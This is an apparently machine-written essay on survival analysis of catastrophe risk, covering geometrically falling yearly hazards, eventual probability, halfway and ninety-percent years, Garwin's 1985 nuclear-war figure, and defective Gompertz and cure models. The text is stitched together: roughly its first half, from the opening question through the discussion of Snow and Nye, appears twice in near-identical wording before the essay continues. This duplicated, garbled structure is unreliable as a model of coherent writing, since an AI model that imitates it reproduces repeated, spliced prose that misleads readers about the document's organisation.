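# When half or ninety percent of a catastrophe's eventual probability has accrued: timing percentiles under a geometrically falling risk

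## How can a risk that never reaches zero leave a good chance that the catastrophe never happens?

The eventual probability of a catastrophe is the chance that it ever happens. People who assess the risk of a nuclear war or a severe pandemic usually state it for a year or a decade, and converting that to an eventual probability requires an assumption about how the yearly risk changes over time. If the yearly risk stays constant, the catastrophe will eventually happen. If it falls by a constant fraction each year, the eventual probability can be well below one, even though the yearly risk never reaches zero. A forecaster can then ask by which year half of that eventual probability has accrued, and by which year ninety percent has.

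The mathematics belongs to survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long people, machines and other things last before they die or fail. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a review of the statistics of extreme old age, traces the field to John Graunt's life table of 1662. The field's terms apply fairly easily to catastrophes, and nuclear war is the classic example.

### Hazard, survival and accrued probability

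*Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, an undated Stanford text, argues that people who ask for "the probability of a nuclear war" should ask for the probability per year instead. A probability with no time period means very little, because a chance of 0.1 percent a year amounts to about 1 percent over ten years and roughly 10 percent over a hundred.

The yearly figure is the hazard, the probability that the catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before. The condition excludes worlds where the catastrophe has already happened, since they are no longer at risk of it. *Survival Analysis Revisited* (2025) uses continuous time, where the hazard is a rate (events per unit of time) and not a probability. When time is counted in whole years, as it is here, a probability is enough.

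The survival probability S(n) is the probability that no catastrophe has happened by the end of year n. It equals the product of one minus the hazard for each year through year n. The accrued probability F(n) = 1 − S(n) is the probability that a catastrophe has happened by then. The eventual probability P is the value that F(n) approaches as n grows.

Suppose the hazard is 1 percent in year 1 and 0.8 percent in year 2. The probability of getting through the first year without the catastrophe is 0.99, and the probability of getting through both is 0.99 × 0.992 = 0.98208, so the accrued probability after two years is 1.79 percent. This is slightly less than the 1.80 percent you get by adding the two hazards, because the second year's hazard applies only in the 99 percent of cases where the catastrophe didn't happen in the first. The table extends the calculation to five years, with each hazard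 80 percent of the one before, and compares it with a hazard that stays at 1 percent.

| Year | Falling hazard | Survival probability | Accrued probability | Accrued probability if the hazard stays at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 99.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 2 | 0.80% | 98.21% | 1.79% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 0.64% | 97.58% | 2.42% | 2.97% |
| 4 | 0.51% | 97.08% | 2.92% | 3.94% |
| 5 | 0.41% | 96.68% | 3.32% | 4.90% |
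| Without end | approaches 0 | 95.11% | 4.89% | 100% |

The two paths carry similar, modest risks over five years but diverge in the bottom row. With a constant hazard h, the probability of surviving n years is S(n) = (1 − h)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows because 1 − h is less than one. At 1 percent a year, the accrued probability passes one half in year 69 and 99 percent in year 459. Cutting the hazard to 0.1 percent delays the 99 percent mark to about 4,600 years. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks 2008) asks what it would take for data, a species or a civilization to last forever, and finds that the chance is exactly zero under any constant yearly risk. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras 2019) makes the same point about nuclear war, which becomes nearly certain over enough years even at a very low annual likelihood, provided that likelihood is "nondecreasing".

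### Why a geometrically falling hazard leaves something over

Now let each year's hazard be a fixed fraction of the last. Write p for the starting risk, the hazard in year 1, and r for the reduction factor, the number below one that turns each year's hazard into the next year's. A reduction factor of 0.8 means a fall of 20 percent a year. The hazards run p, pr, pr², and so on (a geometric decline), and

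S(n) = (1 − p)(1 − pr)(1 − pr²) ⋯ (1 − prⁿ⁻¹).

This is also an ever longer product of numbers below one, but unlike the product in the constant case, it doesn't shrink to zero, because its factors approach one fast enough. Whether factors approach one fast enough depends on the sum of the hazards.

That sum is A = p + pr + pr² + …. Multiplying A by r gives every term except the first, so A − rA = p, and A = p/(1 − r). The sum of the infinitely many hazards is therefore finite, even though none of them is zero.

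For small risks, the good chance of avoiding the catastrophe follows from the fact that the chance of at least one of several events happening is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. The risks here sum to p/(1 − r), so the eventual probability cannot exceed that. In the low-risk example, with a starting risk of 1 percent and a reduction factor of 0.8, the ceiling is 0.01/0.2, or 5 percent, which leaves at least a 95 percent chance that the catastrophe never happens.

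For large risks, the ceiling can be useless. In the high-risk example, with a starting risk of 10 percent and a reduction factor of 0.95, the hazards sum to 2, and a ceiling of 200 percent rules nothing out. But the same reasoning works from any later year onward. After 14 years the remaining hazards sum to 2 × 0.95¹⁴, about 0.98, so a world that has avoided the catastrophe until then has at least a 2 percent chance of never suffering it. The chance of getting through those 14 years is also above zero, so the product of the two, which is the overall chance that the catastrophe never happens, is above zero.

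The converse also holds. Since 1 − x is never larger than e⁻ˣ, S(n) is never larger than exp(−the sum of the first n hazards). If that sum grows without limit, the survival probability goes to zero. So, provided no single year makes the catastrophe certain, permanent survival is possible exactly when the hazards have a finite sum. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) reaches the same condition for an economy whose technologies might destroy it. It defines cumulative risk as the area under the curve of hazard against time, and shows that civilization can survive in the long run only if that area is finite. *Is there a cap on longevity?* explains that, in lifetime data, a finite total hazard leaves some probability that the event never happens. Statisticians sometimes call this probability the "cure fraction".

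Some hazards fall too slowly to meet the condition. A geometric decline always meets it, for any starting risk below 100 percent and no matter how close the reduction factor is to one.

### A shortcut, and when to trust it

No simple closed formula gives the infinite product, but a good approximation does exist. Define the cumulative hazard as H = −ln(1 − P). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and each factor contributes −ln(1 − x) = x + x²/2 + x³/3 + …, where x is that year's hazard. When the hazards are small, the squares and higher powers hardly matter, H is close to p/(1 − r), and

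P ≈ 1 − exp(−p/(1 − r)).

The largest term the shortcut leaves out is p²/(2(1 − r²)). This is p/(2(1 + r)) times the term it keeps, a factor between p/4 and p/2 for every possible r. The shortcut's accuracy therefore depends on the starting risk and hardly at all on how fast the risk falls. Its result is always too low.

In the low-risk example, the shortcut gives 4.88 percent, against 4.89 for the exact product. In the high-risk example it gives 86.5 percent against 87.2, still close enough for most purposes. The error becomes serious when the starting risk is very large, as in an example from Eubanks. Someone keeps data on a hard drive that has a one-half chance of failing each year. After each year they add another independent copy, and they rebuild any failed drive from the others. The data are lost only if every drive fails in the same year, so the hazards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on,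 which is a geometric decline with p and r both equal to one half. Eubanks computes a survival probability of 0.289, so the probability of eventually losing the data is 71 percent, while the shortcut gives 63 percent.

### Garwin's five percent

The low-risk example comes from Richard Garwin, a physicist who had helped design the hydrogen bomb and had advised the US Defense Department for thirty years. In *Is There A Way Out?* (1985), a Harper's forum, he denied that nuclear war was inevitable. He said that if the probability is 1 percent this year, and people manage to reduce it each year to 80 percent of the previous year's figure, the cumulative probability "for all time will be 5 percent". He called this "not bad", given that nothing else on offer could change the deterrent relationship within fifteen or twenty years.

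The arithmetic is sound. Five percent is the sum of the hazards, and the exact figure is 4.89. Eubanks has a helpful way of picturing it. The quantity 1/(1 − r), which Eubanks calls the "years at risk", is the number of years at the starting risk that would carry as much danger as the whole infinite future. For a reduction factor of 0.8 it is five. That is why the accrued probability after five years at a constant 1 percent, 4.90 percent, nearly matches what Garwin's falling hazard accrues in all of time. (The match is not exact because Eubanks applies the geometric decline to the logarithm of each year's survival probability, and Garwin applies it to the hazard.)

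The 5 percent figure depends on a steep and sustained fall in the yearly risk. On Garwin's path, that risk is about 1 in 930 by year 11, 1 in 8,700 by year 21 and 1 in 81,000 by year 31. In the same forum, Garwin proposed that the United States temporarily put half its nuclear forces out of action, invite the Soviet Union to follow within six weeks, and eventually shrink its own deterrent to about 1,000 warheads. Such a programme could plausibly have lowered the risk a good deal, but it is harder to see why the risk would keep falling by a fifth every year in the fourth decade, after the warheads had been cut, and Garwin did not explain this. The calculation shows that a dangerous world can have a good chance of never suffering the war, but Garwin's "if" left open whether the actual world was on such a path.

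Garwin did not apply a falling hazard to every risk. Scouras reports that in 2007 Garwin put the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack on an American or European city at 20 percent a year. Scouras calculates that this would mean about a 90 percent chance of an attack within a decade if the rate stayed constant. Both calculations use a factor of 0.8, but in the 1985 case it multiplies the hazard, which soon becomes negligible, while in the 2007 case it multiplies the probability that no attack has happened, which becomes negligible instead.

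### Is nuclear war inevitable?

Garwin was arguing against an old view. Nye (2023), in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, recalls that the novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow said in 1960 that nuclear war within a decade was "a mathematical certainty", and that many people thought the exaggeration would be justified if war came within a century. Snow's *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science* is more careful, though it may not be the statement Nye has in mind. In it, Snow says that accepting restrictions on nuclear arms, starting with an agreement to stop tests, carries a finite risk. He claims certainty only about the alternative, in which there is no agreement, the arms race accelerates, other countries join in, and within ten years at most "some of those bombs are going off".

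Snow based that certainty on the statistical argument that, with enough weapons in enough hands, some will explode through accident, folly or madness. This is correct in the long run if the hazard is steady or rising, but it doesn't justify his ten-year limit. A constant hazard would have to be about 37 percent a year for the cumulative probability to reach 99 percent in a decade, and repeated chances alone don't imply a hazard that high.

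Nye presents the general argument as some advocates of abolition make it. If you flip a coin once, the chance of heads is 50 percent; if you flip it ten times, the chance of at least one head is 99.9 percent. In the same way, a 1 percent chance of nuclear war in forty years becomes 99 percent after eight thousand years. (The 99 percent figure is wrong. A constant 1 percent risk per forty years gives about 87 percent after eight thousand years and reaches 99 percent only after about eighteen thousand. The correction doesn't undermine the argument.) The next step in the argument is that even if we halved the risk every year, it would never reach zero.

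The risk never reaches zero, but that doesn't make the catastrophe certain. If the annual risk of war starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the probability that war ever happens is just under 2 percent. Inferring certainty from a risk that never reaches zero assumes that hazards above zero must have an infinite sum, and a geometric decline is the standard counterexample.

Nye instead objects that the coin metaphor assumes independent probabilities. He compares human affairs to loaded dice, where one throw changes the odds on the next. War was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 had frightened the leaders involved. The history is persuasive, but independence seems to me the wrong assumption to attack, or at least not quite the right one.

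## How can a risk that never reaches zero leave a good chance that the catastrophe never happens?

The eventual probability of a catastrophe is the chance that it ever happens. People usually estimate the risk of a nuclear war or a severe pandemic for a year or a decade, so calculating the eventual probability requires an assumption about how the yearly risk changes. If the yearly risk stays constant, the catastrophe will eventually happen. If the yearly risk falls by a constant fraction each year, it never reaches zero, but the eventual probability can still be well below one. A forecaster can then ask by which year half, or ninety percent, of that eventual probability will have accrued.

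The mathematics comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long people or things last before they die or fail. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a review of the statistics of extreme old age, dates the field's beginnings to John Graunt's life table of 1662. Its vocabulary carries over easily to catastrophes, and nuclear war is the classic case.

### Hazard, survival and accrued probability

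A probability of nuclear war means very little without a time period. *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, an undated Stanford text, says the correct question is the probability each year, though people often ask for just "the probability of a nuclear war". A chance of 0.1 percent a year amounts to about 1 percent over ten years and roughly 10 percent over a hundred.

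The yearly figure is the hazard, which is the probability that the catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before. The condition is needed because a world that has already had the catastrophe is no longer at risk of it. *Survival Analysis Revisited* (2025) uses continuous time, where the hazard is a rate (events per unit of time). This section counts time in whole years, so the hazard can be a probability.

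The survival probability S(n) is the probability that no catastrophe has happened by the end of year n. It is the product of one minus the hazard for each year through year n. The accrued probability F(n) = 1 − S(n) is the probability that a catastrophe has happened by then. The eventual probability P is the limit of F(n) as n grows.

Suppose the hazard is 1 percent in year 1 and 0.8 percent in year 2. The probability of no catastrophe is 0.99 after the first year and 0.99 × 0.992 = 0.98208 after the second, so the accrued probability after two years is 1.79 percent. Adding the two hazards would give 1.80 percent, which is slightly too high because the second year's hazard applies only in the 99 percent of cases where no catastrophe occurred in the first. The table extends this calculation to five years, with each hazard 80 percent of the one before, and compares it with a hazard that stays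 at 1 percent.

| Year | Falling hazard | Survival probability | Accrued probability | Accrued probability if the hazard stays at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 99.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 2 | 0.80% | 98.21% | 1.79% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 0.64% | 97.58% | 2.42% | 2.97% |
| 4 | 0.51% | 97.08% | 2.92% | 3.94% |
| 5 | 0.41% | 96.68% | 3.32% | 4.90% |
| Without end | approaches 0 | 95.11% | 4.89% | 100% |

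The two paths carry similar, modest risks over five years but diverge in the bottom row. With a constant hazard h, the survival probability is S(n) = (1 − h)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. At 1 percent a year, the accrued probability passes one half in year 69 and 99 percent in year 459. Cutting the hazard to 0.1 percent only delays the 99 percent mark until about year 4,600. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, asked what it would take for data, a species or a civilization to last forever, and found that the chance is exactly zero under any constant yearly risk. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, likewise argues that even a very low annual likelihood of nuclear war leads to near certainty over enough years, provided that the likelihood is "nondecreasing".

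### Why a geometrically falling hazard leaves something over

Now let each year's hazard be a fixed fraction of the last. Write p for the starting risk, the hazard in year 1, and r for the reduction factor, the number below one that turns each year's hazard into the next year's. A reduction factor of 0.8 means a fall of 20 percent a year. The hazards run p, pr, pr², and so on (a geometric decline), and

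S(n) = (1 − p)(1 − pr)(1 − pr²) ⋯ (1 − prⁿ⁻¹).

This is also an ever longer product of numbers below one, but it doesn't shrink to zero as the constant case does, because its factors approach one fast enough. Whether they approach it fast enough depends on the sum of the hazards.

That sum is A = p + pr + pr² + …. Multiplying A by r gives every term except the first, so A − rA = p, and A = p/(1 − r). This total is finite even though there are infinitely many hazards and none of them is zero.

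When the risks are small, adding them up is enough to explain why the catastrophe may never happen. The chance that it happens in any particular year is at most that year's hazard, and the chance that it ever happens is at most the sum of the chances for each year. The eventual probability therefore cannot exceed the sum of all the yearly hazards, which is p/(1 − r). For a starting risk of 1 percent and a reduction factor of 0.8 (the low-risk example), that ceiling is 0.01/0.2, or 5 percent, which leaves at least a 95 percent chance that the catastrophe never happens.

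The sum of the hazards is useless as a ceiling on the probability of catastrophe when it is 1 or more. In the high-risk example, with a starting risk of 10 percent and a reduction factor of 0.95, the hazards sum to 2. But the same reasoning works from any later year onward. After 14 years the remaining hazards sum to 2 × 0.95¹⁴, about 0.98, so a world that has avoided the catastrophe until then has at least a small chance of never suffering it. The chance of avoiding it for those 14 years is also above zero, so the product of the two, which is the chance that the catastrophe never happens, is above zero.

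The converse also holds. Since 1 − x is never larger than e⁻ˣ, S(n) is never larger than exp(−the sum of the first n hazards), so the survival probability goes to zero if that sum grows without limit. Provided no single year brings certain catastrophe, permanent survival is therefore possible exactly when the hazards have a finite sum. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, reach the same condition for a civilization whose technologies might destroy it. They plot the hazard against time, call the area under the curve cumulative risk, and show that long-run survival is possible only if the area is finite. The same condition applies to lifetime data. When the total hazard stays finite, as *Is there a cap on longevity?* explains, there is some probability that the event never happens, which statisticians sometimes call the "cure fraction".

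Some hazards fall too slowly to meet the condition, but a geometric decline always meets it, for any starting risk below 100 percent and any reduction factor below one.

### A shortcut, and when to trust it

No simple formula gives the infinite product exactly, but there is a good approximation. Define the cumulative hazard as H = −ln(1 − P). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and each factor contributes −ln(1 − x) = x + x²/2 + x³/3 + …, where x is that year's hazard. When the hazards are small, the squares and higher powers hardly matter, H is close to p/(1 − r), and

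P ≈ 1 − exp(−p/(1 − r)).

The largest omitted term is p²/(2(1 − r²)). Dividing it by p/(1 − r) gives p/(2(1 + r)), which lies between p/4 and p/2 for every possible r. So the shortcut, which always gives too low a value, has an accuracy that depends mainly on the starting risk and little on how fast the risk falls.

In the low-risk example, the shortcut gives 4.88 percent, against 4.89 for the exact product. In the high-risk example it gives 86.5 percent against 87.2, which is close enough for most purposes. It is much less accurate when the starting risk is very large, as in an example from Eubanks. Someone keeps data on a hard drive that fails with probability one half each year. After each year they add another independent copy, and they rebuild any failed drive from the others. The data vanish only if every drive fails in the same year, so the hazards run 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a geometric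 decline with p and r both equal to one half. Eubanks computes a survival probability of 0.289, so the owner eventually loses the data with probability 71 percent, whereas the shortcut gives 63 percent.

### Garwin's five percent

The low-risk example comes from Richard Garwin, a physicist who helped design the hydrogen bomb and had advised the US Defense Department for thirty years. In *Is There A Way Out?*, a forum Harper's published in 1985, Garwin denied that nuclear war was inevitable. If the probability is 1 percent this year and we cut it each year to 80 percent of the previous year's figure, he said, the cumulative probability "for all time will be 5 percent". He thought this "not bad", because nothing else on offer could change the deterrent relationship in less than fifteen or twenty years.

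The arithmetic is sound. Five percent is the sum of the hazards, and the exact figure is 4.89. Eubanks has a helpful way of picturing it. The quantity 1/(1 − r), which Eubanks calls the "years at risk", is the number of years at the starting risk that would carry as much danger as the whole infinite future. For a reduction factor of 0.8 it is five. That is why five years at a constant 1 percent, which accrue 4.90 percent, nearly match what Garwin's falling hazard accrues in all of time. (The match is not exact because Eubanks applies the geometric decline to the logarithm of each year's survival probability, and Garwin applies it to the hazard.)

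Garwin's path requires the yearly risk to keep falling, to about 1 in 930 by year 11, 1 in 8,700 by year 21 and 1 in 81,000 by year 31. In the same forum, Garwin proposed that the United States temporarily put half its nuclear forces out of action, invite the Soviet Union to follow within six weeks, and eventually shrink its own deterrent to about 1,000 warheads. Such a programme might well have lowered the risk a good deal. It is harder to see why the risk would still fall by a fifth every year in the fourth decade, when most of the warheads have already gone, and Garwin didn't explain this. The calculation shows that a dangerous world can have a good chance of never suffering the war, but Garwin stated the falling risk as an "if" and left open whether the actual world was on such a path.

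Garwin did not assume that every hazard falls. Scouras records a 2007 estimate in which Garwin put the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack on an American or European city at 20 percent a year, and calculates that this would mean about a 90 percent chance within a decade if the yearly figure held constant. Both calculations use a factor of 0.8, but in the 1985 case it multiplies the hazard, which soon becomes negligible, while in the 2007 case it multiplies the survival probability, which becomes negligible instead.

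### Is nuclear war inevitable?

Garwin was speaking against a long-held view. Nye (2023), in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, recalls that the novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow said in 1960 that nuclear war within a decade was "a mathematical certainty", and that many people thought this exaggerated claim would be justified if war came within a century. Snow was more careful in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, though that essay may not be the statement Nye has in mind. He wrote that accepting restrictions on nuclear arms, starting with an agreement to stop tests, carries a finite risk. He treated only the alternative as certain, in which there is no agreement, the arms race accelerates, other countries join in, and within ten years at most "some of those bombs are going off".

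Snow based that certainty on statistics, arguing that with enough weapons in enough hands, some will explode through accident, folly or madness. This is correct in the long run if the hazard is steady or rising, but it doesn't show that an explosion will happen within ten years. A constant hazard would have to be about 37 percent a year to reach a cumulative 99 percent in a decade, and repeating a risk every year doesn't make the yearly risk that high.

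Nye describes the general argument as some advocates of abolition make it. The chance of heads is 50 percent in one coin flip, and the chance of at least one head in ten flips is 99.9 percent. In the same way, a 1 percent chance of nuclear war in forty years becomes 99 percent after eight thousand years. (The last figure is a mistake. A constant 1 percent per forty years gives about 87 percent after eight thousand years and reaches 99 percent only after some eighteen thousand. The correction does not change the argument's logic.) The next step in the argument is that even if we halved the risk every year, it would never reach zero.

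A risk can stay above zero forever without making the catastrophe certain. If the hazard starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the eventual probability is just under 2 percent. Inferring certainty from a risk that never reaches zero assumes that hazards above zero must have an infinite sum, but the hazards in this example add up to only 2 percent.

Nye makes a different objection, that the coin metaphor assumes independent probabilities. He says human affairs are more like loaded dice, where one throw changes the odds on the next. In his example, war was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 had frightened the leaders who came through it. The history is persuasive, but the inevitability argument depends on the hazards not dwindling, rather than on independence. Each year's hazard is already conditional on the world having avoided war in every earlier year, so the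 product formula holds however strongly one year's events affect the next. A crisis that lowers the hazard once, for example from 1 percent to half a percent, roughly doubles the wait but leaves eventual war just as certain. To avoid that outcome, new lessons would have to keep lowering the hazard. Nye also makes the stronger claim that the right choices can in principle bring the probability close to its asymptote, and he quotes Garwin's 5 percent as a risk people could live moral lives with.

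In *The Probability of Nuclear War*, Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989) analysed a general model of the same kind, with a starting probability and an annual reduction factor, and stressed the importance of the reduction factor. They found that a constant reduction factor keeps the eventual probability below one, whatever the starting probability. The eventual probability goes to one if there is no reduction, or if the proportional reduction itself shrinks at a constant rate. In the second case, the annual risk levels off above zero.

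Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, argues that nuclear war is on the way "barring major change" and that catastrophe is inevitable in the long run "if nothing is done". Both halves of the 1989 result are true, but Rendall relies on the half that assumes no reduction in risk, while the other assumes that somebody does something effective every year. Rendall also cites the 1989 paper for a claim that seems to contradict this second half, that any event with a non-zero probability over a finite period is all but inevitable, given long enough. Without Rendall's conditions, that claim is too strong, and Garwin's example refutes it. Rendall denies that the argument makes war inevitable whatever anyone does, because nuclear weapons may become obsolete, or stable peace may spread as it has within Western Europe. Either development could give the hazards a finite sum.

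Rendall and Garwin disagree almost entirely about the reduction factor. The mathematics is not in dispute, and their starting risks are similar. Rendall thinks the annual risk is closer to one in a hundred than one in a million, and Garwin began at roughly one in a hundred. If the risk stays at 1 percent a year for a century, the accrued probability is 63 percent; if it falls as Garwin supposed, the accrued probability stays under 5 percent. Rendall argues that partial human control over the risk makes no difference, since people also have some control over pandemics and cannot avoid them in perpetuity. That argument works if control only holds the risk steady, but not if control keeps improving. The paper supports Rendall's pessimism better when it explains why governments don't keep improving control: the danger seldom looks urgent, the burden of acting falls on the present generation,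 and much of the expected harm from not acting falls on later ones.

Deterrence might also be unable to keep getting safer, even if governments want it to. At the Harper's forum, Robert Johansen of the World Policy Institute told Garwin and the others that deterrence must have some probability of failing in the long run, or "it would cease to deter". That is compatible with Garwin's calculation, which allows a 5 percent probability of failure. A stronger version of the argument would contradict it: if a nuclear threat stays credible only while the yearly danger exceeds some fixed minimum, the hazards cannot have a finite sum if states rely on the threat forever. Nye agrees that deterrence requires some prospect of use, but replies that history shows the prospect need not be very high. Even a very low minimum, however, adds up to certainty if it is repeated every year without end. Garwin's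 5 percent therefore requires either that deterrence keep working as the yearly danger shrinks towards zero, or that the world at some point stop depending on it.

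## How are the halfway year and the ninety-percent year defined and calculated?

Garwin's 5 percent is a probability over all of time, so it doesn't show when the catastrophe is likely to happen. A 5 percent risk calls for quite different plans if it is concentrated in the next three years than if it is spread over three centuries. In their 1989 model of nuclear war, Avenhaus and colleagues approximated the eventual probability and derived measures of how quickly the accrued probability converges to it. The halfway year and the ninety-percent year are two simple measures of that kind.

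### A percentile among the worlds where it happens

Pick a share q, such as 0.5 or 0.9. The year for that share is the smallest n for which

F(n) ≥ qP.

The halfway year uses q = 0.5 and the ninety-percent year uses q = 0.9. On Garwin's path, the eventual probability P is 4.89 percent, so the halfway year is the first year that ends with an accrued probability of at least 2.45 percent.

Dividing both sides by P gives F(n)/P ≥ q. The left side is the probability that the catastrophe has happened by the end of year n, given that it happens at some point. So the year for share q is a percentile of the catastrophe's date, conditional on the catastrophe ever happening. If 100,000 worlds all started on Garwin's path, about 4,890 of them would eventually have the war. If we sorted only those worlds by the date of their war, the one in the middle would have it in year 4, which is the halfway year.

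An unconditional percentile is calculated over all worlds, including those where the catastrophe never happens. It is the smallest n for which F(n) ≥ q, and it exists only if q is below P, because the accrued probability approaches P without reaching it. Garwin's path has no unconditional median, or even an unconditional fifth percentile. In the high-risk example (a starting risk of 10 percent and a reduction factor of 0.95), the eventual probability is 87.2 percent, so the unconditional median exists. It is year 8, one year after the halfway year, which requires an accrued probability of only 43.6 percent. The unconditional ninetieth percentile doesn't exist, because 12.8 percent of worlds never have the catastrophe, but the ninety-percent year does exist and is year 27.

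The "lethal durations" in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) are unconditional percentiles. The LD50 is the time at which a civilization has a one-half chance of having unintentionally silenced itself through its own technology. In the baseline model, the number of entities that could cause this stays constant, so the hazard does too, and every percentile exists. If the number grew by 1 percent a year, an LD50 of 600 years would shrink to roughly 190. A falling hazard can mean that there is no LD50. An LD50 of 600 years corresponds to a hazard of about 0.12 percent a year, and if that hazard fell by 0.2 percent of its value each year, the eventual probability would be 44 percent, too low for an LD50 to exist. The halfway point, when half of that 44 percent has accrued, would still exist, at about 280 years.

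### Calculating the years by hand

The calculation needs nothing more than a spreadsheet:

1. List the hazards p, pr, pr² and so on, and multiply out the survival probabilities S(1), S(2), S(3), keeping every one.
2. Continue until the product settles, and take P as one minus the value it settles at.
3. Multiply P by the share q.
4. Go back to the top of the list and find the first year in which 1 − S(n) is at least qP.

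The second step needs a stopping rule, because the product can look settled while a lot of risk remains. The sum of the remaining hazards, prⁿ/(1 − r) after n years, is an upper bound on the risk still to come, so the calculation can stop once this sum is small enough. The sum falls below one in a million after 49 years in the low-risk example and after 283 years in the high-risk example. Stopping the high-risk product at year 30 would give an eventual probability of 80.3 percent, a halfway year of 6 and a ninety-percent year of 19. The halfway year would be only one year too early, but the ninety-percent year would be eight years too early.

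Here are the results for both examples, with the accrued probability just before and just after each threshold.

| | Low-risk example | High-risk example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting risk | 1% | 10% |
| Reduction factor | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Eventual probability | 4.89% | 87.2% |
| Half of the eventual probability | 2.45% | 43.6% |
| Accrued one year before the halfway year | 2.42% (year 3) | 42.6% (year 6) |
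| Accrued by the end of the halfway year | 2.92% (year 4) | 46.8% (year 7) |
| **Halfway year** | **4** | **7** |
| Ninety percent of the eventual probability | 4.40% | 78.5% |
| Accrued one year before the ninety-percent year | 4.38% (year 10) | 78.2% (year 26) |
| Accrued by the end of the ninety-percent year | 4.48% (year 11) | 78.8% (year 27) |
| **Ninety-percent year** | **11** | **27** |
| Hazard halving time | 3.1 years | 13.5 years |

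In the low-risk case, the halfway year is 4, but 49.5 percent of the eventual probability has already accrued by the end of year 3. A forecaster who rounds that to 50 before applying the definition will get year 3 instead. If the risk within each year is spread evenly, the halfway point comes about eighteen days into year 4. A reduction factor of 0.797 instead of 0.8 would also make the halfway year 3, and nobody can estimate the yearly decline in the risk of nuclear war to three decimal places. The difference between a halfway year of 3 and one of 4 therefore means little.

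A halfway year is hard to interpret unless the reader knows when the forecast starts and how its years are numbered. Garwin spoke in 1985 and gave 1 percent as the risk "this year", which makes 1985 year 1, 1988 the halfway year and 1995 the ninety-percent year. Someone who labels 1985 "year 0" would call the halfway year "year 3" instead of "year 4", but it would still be 1988. A forecaster who began a year later, after the world had got through 1985, would have a starting risk of 0.8 percent and a halfway year of 1989. The eventual probability would also fall to 3.9 percent, because the forecast would no longer include the risk in 1985.

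### A closed formula

Continuous time avoids the jumps between whole years and gives a formula. Let the hazard be a rate that starts at h and falls smoothly as h·e^(−kt), where k is the rate of decline. The hazard accumulated by time t is the area under this curve,

(h/k)(1 − e^(−kt)).

As t grows, the bracket approaches one, so the cumulative hazard over all time is H = h/k. The probability of surviving to time t is e raised to minus the accumulated hazard, which gives

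S(t) = exp(−H(1 − e^(−kt))) and P = 1 − e^(−H).

To find the time t(q) at which a share q of P has accrued, set 1 − S(t) equal to qP. Taking logarithms gives H(1 − e^(−kt)) = −ln(1 − qP), and solving for t gives

t(q) = −(1/k) · ln[1 + ln(1 − qP)/H].

Both logarithms are of numbers between zero and one, so both are negative, and t(q) comes out positive.

For yearly figures, k = −ln r and H = −ln(1 − P), where P is the exact eventual probability. If P isn't available, the shortcut p/(1 − r) approximates H. In the low-risk example, k is 0.223 and H is 0.0501, so the initial rate h = kH is 1.12 percent a year. This is slightly above the 1 percent starting risk because h is the rate at the first instant, while the starting risk covers a whole year in which the rate is already falling.

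For the low-risk example, the formula gives 3.05 years for the halfway point and 10.2 years for the ninety-percent point. For the high-risk example, it gives 6.4 and 26.8 years. Rounding each figure up gives the correct year from the table, but interpolating between the yearly totals puts the high-risk halfway point at 6.2 years instead of 6.4. They differ because a 10 percent chance over a year corresponds to a rate of about 10.5 percent, and this upward correction is larger for the big early hazards than for the small later ones. The yearly path therefore has slightly more of its risk early on than the smooth curve does. The formula is exact at the end of every year for the kind of path that Eubanks uses, in which the logarithm of each year's survival probability falls geometrically.

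### The Gompertz curve with its sign reversed

The smooth version is a Gompertz distribution with a negative ageing parameter. In 1825 Benjamin Gompertz proposed that human mortality rises exponentially with age, which gives a hazard of b·e^(ax) at age x, where a is positive and measures how fast people age. When a is negative, the hazard falls each year instead. Setting b = h and a = −k gives the geometrically falling hazard.

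The change of sign also means that the event may never happen. In documentation for the statistical language R, Christopher Jackson notes that a negative a gives a probability exp(b/a) of "living forever", which is e^(−H) in the notation used here. The software returns infinity for any percentile that doesn't exist, so a forecaster who enters Garwin's path and requests the median will get infinity. That is correct across all worlds, including those where the catastrophe never happens. To get the halfway point, the forecaster has to request the percentile at qP, here 2.45 percent, which gives 3.05 years.

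Statisticians call distributions of this kind defective because the accrued probability adds up to less than one. *The Bivariate Defective Gompertz Distribution Based on Clayton Copula* (2020) credits Cantor and Shuster with introducing the defective Gompertz in 1992, and writes the hazard in the same falling form. Silva Neto, Louzada Neto and Tomazella (2025), in *Regression modeling for cure factors on uterine cancer data*, point out the advantage that the share of patients who never have the event follows from the hazard's two parameters, so there is no third parameter to estimate.

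The drawback is that the hazard can only fall. The 2020 paper calls this an important limitation, and it would matter for a technology whose danger grows for a decade before safeguards catch up. Silva Neto and colleagues use a more flexible version that raises the accrued probability to a power ψ. When ψ is above one, the hazard starts at zero, rises and then declines. The percentile years still have a closed formula, because a share q of the new total has accrued exactly when a share q^(1/ψ) of the old total has. With ψ = 2, for example, the new halfway point is the old 71 percent point.

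### Patients who are never going to relapse

Doctors have worked with percentiles of this sort for decades, because a treatment may cure some patients and leave others to relapse. A cure model is a survival model in which some patients never have the event. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, describe the most common type, the mixture model, which separates how many patients ever have the event from when they have it. With P for the share of patients who ever have the event, the model is

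F(t) = P · F₀(t),

where F₀(t) is the share of those patients who have had the event by time t. Since F₀(t) is just F(t)/P, the halfway point is the median of F₀.

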